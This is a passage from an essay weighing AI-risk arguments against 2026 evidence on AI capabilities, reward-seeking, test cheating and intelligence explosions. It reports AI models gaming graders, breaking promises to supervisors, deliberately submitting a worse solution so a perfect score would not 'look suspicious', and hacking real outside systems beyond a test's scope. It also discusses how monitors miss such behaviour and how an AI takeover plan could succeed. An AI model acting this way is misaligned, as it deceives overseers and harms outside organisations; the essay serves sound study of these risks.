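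The exponent in OpenAI's version is roughly n × log log n / √(log n), according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). As n, the number of variables, grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n, but very slowly. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, it is still half of n when n is 2^256, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. The refutation is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but it won't make software faster.

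Two more results came from Anthropic. In November its mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and released it as millions of lines of Lean code. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it takes up more than 250,000 pages.

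In December an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a smaller part of a space that a transformation maps into itself, such as the axis of a spinning globe. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space, must have an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones. Claude constructed a transformation that has none. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three separate proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

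These results matter particularly for Bundy because he spent his career getting computers to prove theorems. He and his colleagues mostly gave their programs explicit rules and search strategies, whereas the new systems learned from text and practice. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him celebrating a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction" and admitting that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI one of these days.

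Bundy's wider field also supplied an essential part of this success. Lean's proof checker is as narrow as Deep Blue. It can't come up with ideas or hold a conversation, but it rejects any proof with a bad step. No mathematician is going to read 250,000 pages, so confidence in the Riemann proof depends on this narrow program checking a general model's output. Few other subjects have anything similar. No program can reliably check a legal strategy or a medical diagnosis, for example, so success in mathematics may lead people to trust the same models too much elsewhere.

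### Physics and forecasting

Mathematics and computer science are close enough that a sceptic could treat them as one narrow area. Physics is a better test because it also requires knowledge of how the world works. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in subjects from particle physics and gravity to biological physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring speciality would take much longer. One problem requires simulating air or water flowing over a flat plate and working out the width of the streaks that first appear near the plate's surface.

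GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, for under $3 each on average. When Chandra and colleagues removed its access to the internet and research papers, it still answered 46. They think the leading models have effectively memorised much of the literature. But as far as they know, the answers to these problems were not in the literature, so a model would have had to adapt known methods to new cases. Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out a leak, because some specialists had used AI to help solve their own problems.

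Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection. GPT-6 Astra is therefore broader than any individual expert on this kind of work, which is nearly the opposite of what Bundy predicted.

Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist and now a science writer, set his own test because experts kept giving him contradictory advice. Some told him that superintelligence was a few years away, and others that language models were close to a ceiling. He challenged AI companies to complete a calculation like one he had attempted himself. Physicists predict what happens when particles collide by adding up corrections called loops, and each extra loop makes the work much harder. Von Hippel chose a task he expected to be hard because it needed so much computation, since nobody can tell in advance how hard it will be to have a new idea. Claude met the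 challenge within a month, as von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* on Anthropic's website.

Forecasting contests test a wider range of knowledge, because their questions can cover elections, wars, prices or sport. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before. AFP covered the result in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), as did the *Hindustan Times*.

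A second comparison, in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), was closer. It scored a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20. Forecasting usually requires judging many parts of life from incomplete evidence, so it is hard to call it a narrow skill in Bundy's sense.

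### Where the abilities are still uneven

Much of what sceptics noticed about AI is still true, including the jaggedness Mitchell describes. People who are good at one thing are usually fairly good at similar things, but the same can't be assumed of AI. In her essay, Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

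Two sets of tests from autumn 2026 show how uneven AI's ability can be within a single subject. Chandra and colleagues set precise questions in theoretical physics. In *FrontierPhysics*, Bingran You, Wenjun Ke and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents whole research projects that physicists had already carried out.

| | TheoPhysEval | FrontierPhysics |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A precise question with a checkable answer | A short brief like one from the head of a research group |
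| Size of the collection | 50 problems | 56 projects |
| Original human effort | Typically a day or less for a world expert | At least two weeks per project |
| Requirement for success | The right answer | Correct results and a sound scientific paper |
| Best result | 49 of 50 | 46 of 168 attempts |

In the second test, agents had to review the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. Bingran You and colleagues ran 22 models in 26 configurations, with three attempts at every project, and none succeeded more than 27% of the time. Physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's work found that its main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and that it rarely failed because it didn't know the physics or made mistakes in carrying out a plan.

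The projects were demanding, so the agents may be able to do research despite their low score. The physicists had spent more than 8,000 hours on the original projects, four of which led to papers in *Nature*. Completing even a quarter of such projects would probably have surprised most people who read Bundy's article in 2017. But the large gap between 98% and 27% explains how one physicist can call the models superhuman while a colleague finds them disappointing.

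It also partly supports Tayyar Madabushi's point about the need for clear instructions. GPT-6 Astra needs far less guidance than the models he studied, but agents still do much better when somebody has already worked out exactly what to ask. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists reach a concrete calculation only late in their work, after constructing a theory and deciding which questions about it are worth asking. At the time of their study, agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

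The way developers train models probably explains some of this. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can quickly score an attempt, such as a proof or a numerical answer. Good judgement about research questions is much harder to reward, because a research group may need years to discover whether a question was worth asking. If this explanation is right, progress will be fastest in subjects with quick and reliable checks. Progress in another field could suddenly speed up if someone invents a good way to score its work.

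Another weakness is guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

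Suppose two models each answer 700 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 300, the first model answers 59% wrongly, or 177, and declines to answer 123. The second answers 4% wrongly, or 12, and declines to answer 288. A doctor or lawyer who could not check the answers would be much safer with the second model, even though both give the same number of correct answers.

Bundy wanted AI systems to recognise the limits of their competence and warn their users. The difference between 59% and 4% suggests that developers can get much closer to this with current methods, but that some have made it a lower priority or found it harder to combine with other aims. A low rate alone isn't enough, because a model that refused to answer anything would score 0%.

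Physical work is the clearest remaining limit. Bundy observed that Deep Blue and AlphaGo needed people to move their pieces, and the results in mathematics, physics and forecasting all came from systems that read and write text or code. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but their makers designed them specifically for driving, so they fit Bundy's prediction fairly well. A machine that could prove theorems, cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen and repair the sink would count against it.

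A system with poor physical skills can still be AGI, because only intellectual tasks count. Physical skills matter more to whether a hostile system could succeed without human help.

Mitchell also warns against treating success at tasks as success at a job. Someone who holds a job has to understand how its tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change. The results in FrontierPhysics support her, because the agents knew enough physics and could carry out the steps, but usually failed to turn them into convincing research.

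### The 2025 survey on scaling

Sceptics often cite a survey in the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought AGI was unlikely or very unlikely to come from scaling up current approaches, which means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power.

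The survey is a useful record of opinion at the time, but it predates every result described here. In early 2025 no AI system had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the best forecasting bots were well behind the professionals. Some respondents have probably changed their minds since, while others may have become more confident that something is missing, because the models have improved so much and still can't reliably do a whole research project.

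The majority has not yet been proved wrong, because no system can do every intellectual task that a human can. A respondent could also argue that developers have done more than scale up the approaches of 2025. They have extended reinforcement learning to more kinds of problem and learned to make thousands of agents work together. If these count as new approaches, the majority may have been right that the old ones were not enough.

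But this defence gives little reason to think AGI is far away. Somebody who said in 2025 that the field needed new ideas may have been right, and the new ideas may have arrived within eighteen months. The survey question was about whether one route would lead to AGI, so a person who answered "very unlikely" could still have expected researchers to find another by 2030.

### One premise or the whole argument

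General ability undermines Bundy's reason for thinking that powerful machines were far off. It doesn't show that such machines would be dangerous, because a system could be good at physics, forecasting and programming and still do what people ask.

Joseph Carlsmith's calculation shows how much a sceptic's estimate of the risk depends on her reasons for doubt. The sceptic who doubted only his first premise, and gave it 5%, put the overall risk at about 0.4%. If the events of 2026 persuade her to raise that 5% to 90%, her estimate rises eighteenfold, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how such a system would behave. The overall risk becomes 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 7%.

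The other sceptic also began at about 0.4%, but his reason was that he thought alignment would be fairly easy. If he raises the first premise from 65% to 90%, his estimate only rises to about 0.5%. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives him no particular reason to worry, since it isn't evidence that AI would seek power.

Bundy's warning about dumb machines also still applies. He thought people would assume that a machine with one impressive skill was intelligent in other ways too. That mistake is easier to make with a system that has many impressive skills. Someone who has watched an assistant solve a hard physics problem, draft a contract and fix a program has quite good evidence that it will handle the next task well. That evidence is enough to make her stop checking its work, even though it could still get the task wrong.

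### Whether the gaps keep people safe

A sceptic can accept that AI is no longer narrow and still be reassured that its abilities are uneven. Taking power from humanity would be a long and complicated project, and agents are still much worse at long projects than at precise questions. If a plan had 30 essential steps and a system had a 95% chance of getting each one right, it would have a 21% chance of completing them all (0.95^30).

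This is a good argument about present systems, but the protection it describes could disappear quickly. If the chance of success at each step rises from 95% to 98%, the chance of completing the plan rises from 21% to 55%. An improvement that looks minor on single-task tests could therefore greatly increase what a system can achieve over a week.

The calculation also assumes that a single mistake ruins the plan. If the system can notice a failed step and make one independent second attempt, its chance at each step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all 30 is about 93%. OpenAI's agents could recover from mistakes when they worked on Navier–Stokes, because thousands of them could follow bad ideas without doing harm and Lean would reject a faulty proof. An AI system trying to take over a company's computers might get no second attempt, because its first mistake could alert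 the company's defenders. The gaps in AI's abilities therefore protect people best where mistakes are visible and hard to undo, and protect them less if the system can practise in private.

Uneven ability also creates a danger that narrow machines did not. A hospital that buys a program for diagnosing heart disease knows not to use it for cancer. If it buys a general assistant that is excellent at diagnosing both, the remaining errors may depend on how a nurse words a question or on an irrelevant detail in a patient's notes. The hospital can't write a simple rule limiting the assistant to tasks it does well, because those tasks have no clear boundary. Bundy's safeguard relies on people recognising when a system is beyond its competence, which becomes harder as the failures become rarer and less predictable.

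The same problem affects people who test models for dangerous abilities. A model that is bad at planning an experiment may still be good at planning a cyberattack, even though the two abilities would go together in a person. Testers therefore have to check for each danger separately, and even then a failure may only mean that they worded the task badly or gave the model the wrong tools.

Nobody designed these gaps as safety measures, and developers are trying to close most of them because customers want more reliable products. Professional forecasters went from a comfortable lead to a tie in about a year, and von Hippel's challenge lasted a month. A government that relied on a particular weakness to keep people safe would need warning before that weakness disappeared, and progress on other tasks might not provide it.

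## Whether capable AI would act against human control

Even if AI overcame its current limitations, it would endanger nobody if it reliably did what people wanted. Sceptics such as Scott Fahlman, Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker say that a machine has no drives unless its designers build them in. People who fear a catastrophe reply that training can produce goals nobody chose, and that almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to resist control.

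Neither side thinks that engineers are deliberately programming ambition into their models. They disagree about what training does without anyone intending it, and researchers can partly test that. Their tests could support any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength:

- AI systems sometimes do things that their developers would have forbidden.
- They do so because training has given them aims that conflict with what people want.
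- Those aims lead them to seek power over people, and persist from one task to the next.

The argument for catastrophe requires AI to have a motive for taking power, and unintended behaviour alone doesn't establish one. A lift that stops between floors has no aims, and a student who cheats in every exam may want only good marks. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about cheating.

### How training rewards whatever scores well

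The scores in reinforcement learning come from a grader, which may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. If an answer scores well, training reinforces the habit that produced it, even if the developers would disapprove of that habit.

Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers' tax questions. A second model grades the answers, accepting confident ones that cite a rule and rejecting "I don't know". At the start of training, the first model usually gives the right answer or says that it doesn't know, but in 1% of its attempts it writes whatever the grader is likely to accept.

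The model can answer 90 of the 100 questions correctly, and both habits score a point on each. On the other ten, candour scores nothing. With the grader-pleasing habit, the model makes up a rule each time and the grader accepts six of them, so this habit scores 96 to candour's 90. If each round of training multiplies how often the model uses each habit in proportion to its score, the odds of the grader-pleasing habit rise by a factor of 96/90 per round. After 72 rounds it is the more common habit, and after 150 the model uses it more than 99% of the time.

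Nobody at the company wanted a model that invents tax rules, and they can't detect the problem from the average score, which has gone up. Real training adjusts billions of parameters instead of choosing between two habits, but it favours high scores in the same way.

The company might discover the problem and change the grader to reward admissions of ignorance. The model would then start admitting ignorance, and the problem would seem fixed. But if the model had learned to work out what its grader accepts, it would only have adapted to the new grader, and it might invent rules again wherever it found signs that confident answers scored better.

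### The experiment on o3

A model of this sort is called a reward-seeker. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They tested four versions of the model, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run meant to make it more capable. None of the versions had safety training.

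Telling a model directly what its grader rewards is a poor experiment, because the model may treat the statement as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each version further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while the company's leaders insist on honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished.

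The model then received a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain file-editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke its promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

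A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the invented documents, so they did not corrupt an honest model either. It mostly stopped breaking it when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison with harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leaders preferred, or with a fictitious European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing any new document.

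They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding problems until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version Redwood trained. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so learning one way to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

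This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an unintended aim, or at least something that works like one. It does not show how often o3 deceived the public, because OpenAI gave the released model safety training. The tasks were mostly short, and the rising trend comes from one training run. The further training might also have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

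*Physics of RL* hypothesises that reward-seeking may become more likely as training becomes more varied. The hypothesis is based on a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose developers can run only 1,000 rounds of training. If they use them all on one kind of task, a trick that works on that task can earn rewards in every round. If they spread the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, the same trick can earn rewards in only ten rounds, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards could still earn them in all 1,000.

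In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it starts out very rare. Each further tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same amount.

If the prediction is right, developers face a difficulty, because they also made their models so general by training them on many kinds of problem. But it is still a prediction. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew with more training, but they did not compare varied with narrow training. Developers might also find a way to reward general skill without rewarding attention to the grader.

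### How often models cheat

Models can pursue a score at the expense of the task even when researchers have not invented any documents. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, in which a model got access to the correct answers without permission. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has systematically looked for cheating in its tests of AI models' hacking ability. It counts a model as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The testers did not prompt any model to cheat. Another model read the full record of each attempt, and the institute treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

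Every leading AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. At least two did so despite noticing the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR, a testing organisation, had evaluated with the same tools. The model used its early submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. Versions of o3 without safety training searched for or read their grader in up to a third of their attempts at tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking.

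A model may also take its grader into account without writing about it. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of this in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where the instructions did not mention grading.

Even a low rate of cheating would matter in a widely used product. A model that cheated on 1% of a million tasks would cheat 10,000 times. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

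The figures depend on what the testers count and how well they detect it. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its counts of cheating reflect what its detection tool found and are not an absolute truth about any model. A model that cheats openly will also get a worse figure than one that hides its cheating well.

Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents involving misaligned models. This supports the sceptics' belief that people will act on warnings. It gives less support to the claim that machines have no unwanted tendencies, since such tendencies were part of the reason for the slowdown.

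### Real victims

Some models have taken forbidden actions outside simulations, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

That summer UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

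Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. In all four, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner had connected it to the internet by mistake. This makes the incidents less alarming, because a model that acts on what it has been told may treat real computers as part of an exercise. The same excuse is much weaker for Mythos 5, because AISI's internet connection was intentional.

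Anthropic has given different accounts of what went wrong. In August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It later told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company walked this statement back and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better.

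The August account is more convincing, because a misconfiguration explains how a model could reach real systems but not why it would exceed its instructions when it did. "Misaligned goals" may still be too strong a description. A model that does harm because it is fixed on an assigned exercise is pursuing a goal that people gave it, without enough regard for everything else they care about.

Serious incidents also seem to be rare. After finding the fourth one, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found nothing else as severe. This evidence is limited, because most of the records presumably gave the model no chance to harm an outsider, and a model related to the ones being investigated did much of the reviewing. But if Claude regularly tried to break into other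 people's systems, a search of that size should have found more than four cases.

### Evidence that models can learn to behave

The evidence against the alarming view includes tests that models have passed. A pass is stronger evidence the more likely a dangerous model was to fail. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim of sabotaging its monitors, and that a safe model would always pass. If a dangerous model would pass half the time, a pass should lower her estimate to about 5%. If it would pass 95% of the time, a pass should lower her estimate only to about 9.5%. Her conclusion therefore depends on how realistic she thinks the scenarios were, because a dangerous model may pass by recognising that it is being tested.

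Anthropic has more direct evidence that developers can teach good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own rate of misbehaviour in a test using fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting under temptation. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

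Sceptics need results like this because developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment training has to carry over to new ones. In these experiments some of the training did carry over, apparently because the model had learned reasons that also applied in the new situations.

But Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not, so a company that looked only at the test would have thought the training had worked.

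In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a more pessimistic general assessment. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carried over on the measures they used, because Lindsey was describing what often happens across many attempts. His assessment is the better guide to the current state of the field, though their results give reason to think it could improve.

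### Reading intentions into tests

Sceptics can object to how researchers interpret these experiments, and the best statement of that objection came from inside the field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers who had grown fond of their chimpanzees collected impressive anecdotes and read sentences into strings of signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of the signing followed prompts from its teachers.

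Summerfield and colleagues argued that work on AI similarly relies on striking examples, uses too little theory and readily describes behaviour in human terms. A transcript in which a model plots against its developers can make headlines even though it may be one of a thousand and the scenario may have left the model little else to do.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, adds a problem that grows with ability. A sufficiently capable model can predict what a misaligned AI would do, so it can act like one when a prompt calls for it, even if it would not normally behave that way. A language model has read a great deal of science fiction. If testers put it in a story about an AI that is about to be switched off, it may continue the story in the usual way.

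But the objection also applies to good behaviour, because a model can play the part of a well-behaved assistant. Højmark and colleagues found models doing this when asked directly about graders and users. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In others, models identified the grader's stated preference as a trap and avoided it. Cotra makes the same complaint about the alignment scores that companies publish, since training may have taught the models to game the tests. She thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control.

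The o3 experiment is less open to this criticism than most. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had learned about its grader, swapped the preferences and counted how often it broke its promise, so they did not have to interpret anything it wrote. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

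Even this experiment cannot show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Both would break the promise when the grader rewarded breaking it and keep it when the grader rewarded honesty. Only the model protecting another aim behaves like the patient, dangerous system in the argument for catastrophe.

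A model that is playing a role can still do real damage. Even if Mythos 5 was only playing a hacker in AISI's test, its actions affected organisations. Whether a model is playing a role or has a lasting aim matters for predicting what it will do next, because a role should disappear when the prompt changes, whereas a lasting aim should turn up in unrelated tasks and survive attempts to train it away.

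### METR's verdict on Anthropic

In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic tried to combine such evidence into an overall judgement about its own models, and argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report also covers the dangers of automated AI research and of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and it expects little harm from the forms of misalignment it knows about. It thinks it very unlikely that a severe fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere has gone unnoticed. Faults that appear only in particular contexts are harder to rule out, so it relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage. It admits that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes, and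 that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

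The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, although the endorsement was hardly flattering, and the reviewers say the company's comments changed none of their conclusions.

Both sides can cite METR's verdict. Sceptics can point out that independent experts, who have professional reasons to look for trouble, thought a catastrophe unlikely. But METR's verdict rests on limited ability, so it gives little support to the "no motive" argument. Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, and the judgement has to be made again for each new one. METR (2026) had already reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, though it found parts of the argument weak.

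### From cheating to seeking power

The evidence has refuted the simplest version of the sceptics' claim, that AI will have only the drives its developers build in. During training, o3 developed a preference for pleasing graders over keeping promises, which its developers had not built in. Fahlman, LeCun and Pinker could reply that they meant only drives to survive and dominate, and that narrower claim has held up much better.

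METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents exceeded their authority or deceived people. In 25 of them an agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of these incidents. Some were nearly as severe as what an agent would have to do to start running copies of itself without permission. METR thinks the agents' observed abilities fall well short of keeping such copies running against a determined effort to shut them down.

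Earlier in the year METR had studied agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a machine-made summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR saw no long-term aim of gaining power in training or ordinary use.

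Today's models cheat often and clumsily, which one would not expect from a system patiently waiting for a chance to act against human control, because cheating gives developers reasons to retrain it. The models seem instead to do nearly anything that earns approval. Developers can use this, because a system that acts to gain approval will behave well wherever they can check its work.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking AI has no reason to do as its developers intend when no grader is present, and that if the grader is flawed, the AI will produce what looks right instead of what is right. In the extreme case, it might try to seize control of the grading. This would be an example of instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks power because power helps it achieve another goal. Nobody has seen a model attempt this on a scale that threatened society.

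An agent can also cause trouble with an aim that lasts only as long as its task. In several of the 2026 incidents, agents went after things they had no permission to touch because doing so helped with the task, and they might resist an interruption for the same reason. An aim that ends with the task gives an agent much less reason to make long-term plans, which is reassuring while tasks are short, but companies are now giving agents longer ones.

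The sceptic who thought alignment would be fairly easy now has more reason to reconsider than the successes in mathematics gave him. He put the probability of Joseph Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but tempting ones, at only 3%. That figure is hard to defend when Anthropic's own researchers say that alignment training often generalises poorly. If he raises it to 20%, half of Carlsmith's 40%, and keeps his 90% for the first premise, his estimate of the overall risk rises from about 0.5% to 3.6%. He could reasonably stay well below Carlsmith's figure because some alignment training carries over to new situations. To go higher, he would want to see a model pursue the same aim, one it had not been given, across unrelated tasks, even when doing so lowered its score.

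## Whether progress would outrun correction and a failure would be irreversible

A company that finds a power-seeking model in its tests can retrain it or switch it off. Such a model threatens humanity only if people notice too late or can't undo what it has done. Joseph Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AI systems that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone permanently, and he gave this a 40% chance. Someone who trusts societies to recover might say 10%, which would cut Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5% to 1.3%. Someone who thinks events would move too fast for people to correct the failure might say 80%, which would raise it to 10%.

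The speed of AI research matters because correcting mistakes takes time. Suppose a government needs two years after a serious accident to put in place a rule that prevents the next one. At the old pace of research, models will have improved by two years' worth of progress by then. If research is ten times faster, they will have improved by twenty years' worth, and the rule may cover models that nobody uses any more.

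### The feedback loop

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement. Each improvement in AI adds research capacity, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. The loop speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the work each new improvement requires.

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI does all the research. Each time it doubles the efficiency of its software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes 12 months.

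| Doubling | AI researchers, compared with the start | Months needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | Months needed if each takes 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.1 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.8 | 29.3 |

If the work needed grows 1.5-fold with each doubling, the doublings come faster and faster, and in theory the laboratory would complete infinitely many of them within four years. If the work grows 2.5-fold, there is no explosion. The fifth doubling takes more than twice as long as the first, even though AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers has grown sixteenfold by then.

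Nobody expects software efficiency to double infinitely many times. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each round of self-improvement shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. But if every round took three months and doubled the software's efficiency, it would still become sixteen times as efficient each year. A minimum length for each round therefore rules out a mathematical singularity, but not very abrupt change.

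Ord also points out that models like this one describe growth in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. They may therefore understate the effect if each generation of researchers were cleverer as well as more numerous.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) that this prediction rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the others become, and physical limits eventually end most periods of rapid growth. He thinks anyone who expects intelligence to be an exception needs much better evidence than the prediction's leading defenders have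 offered.

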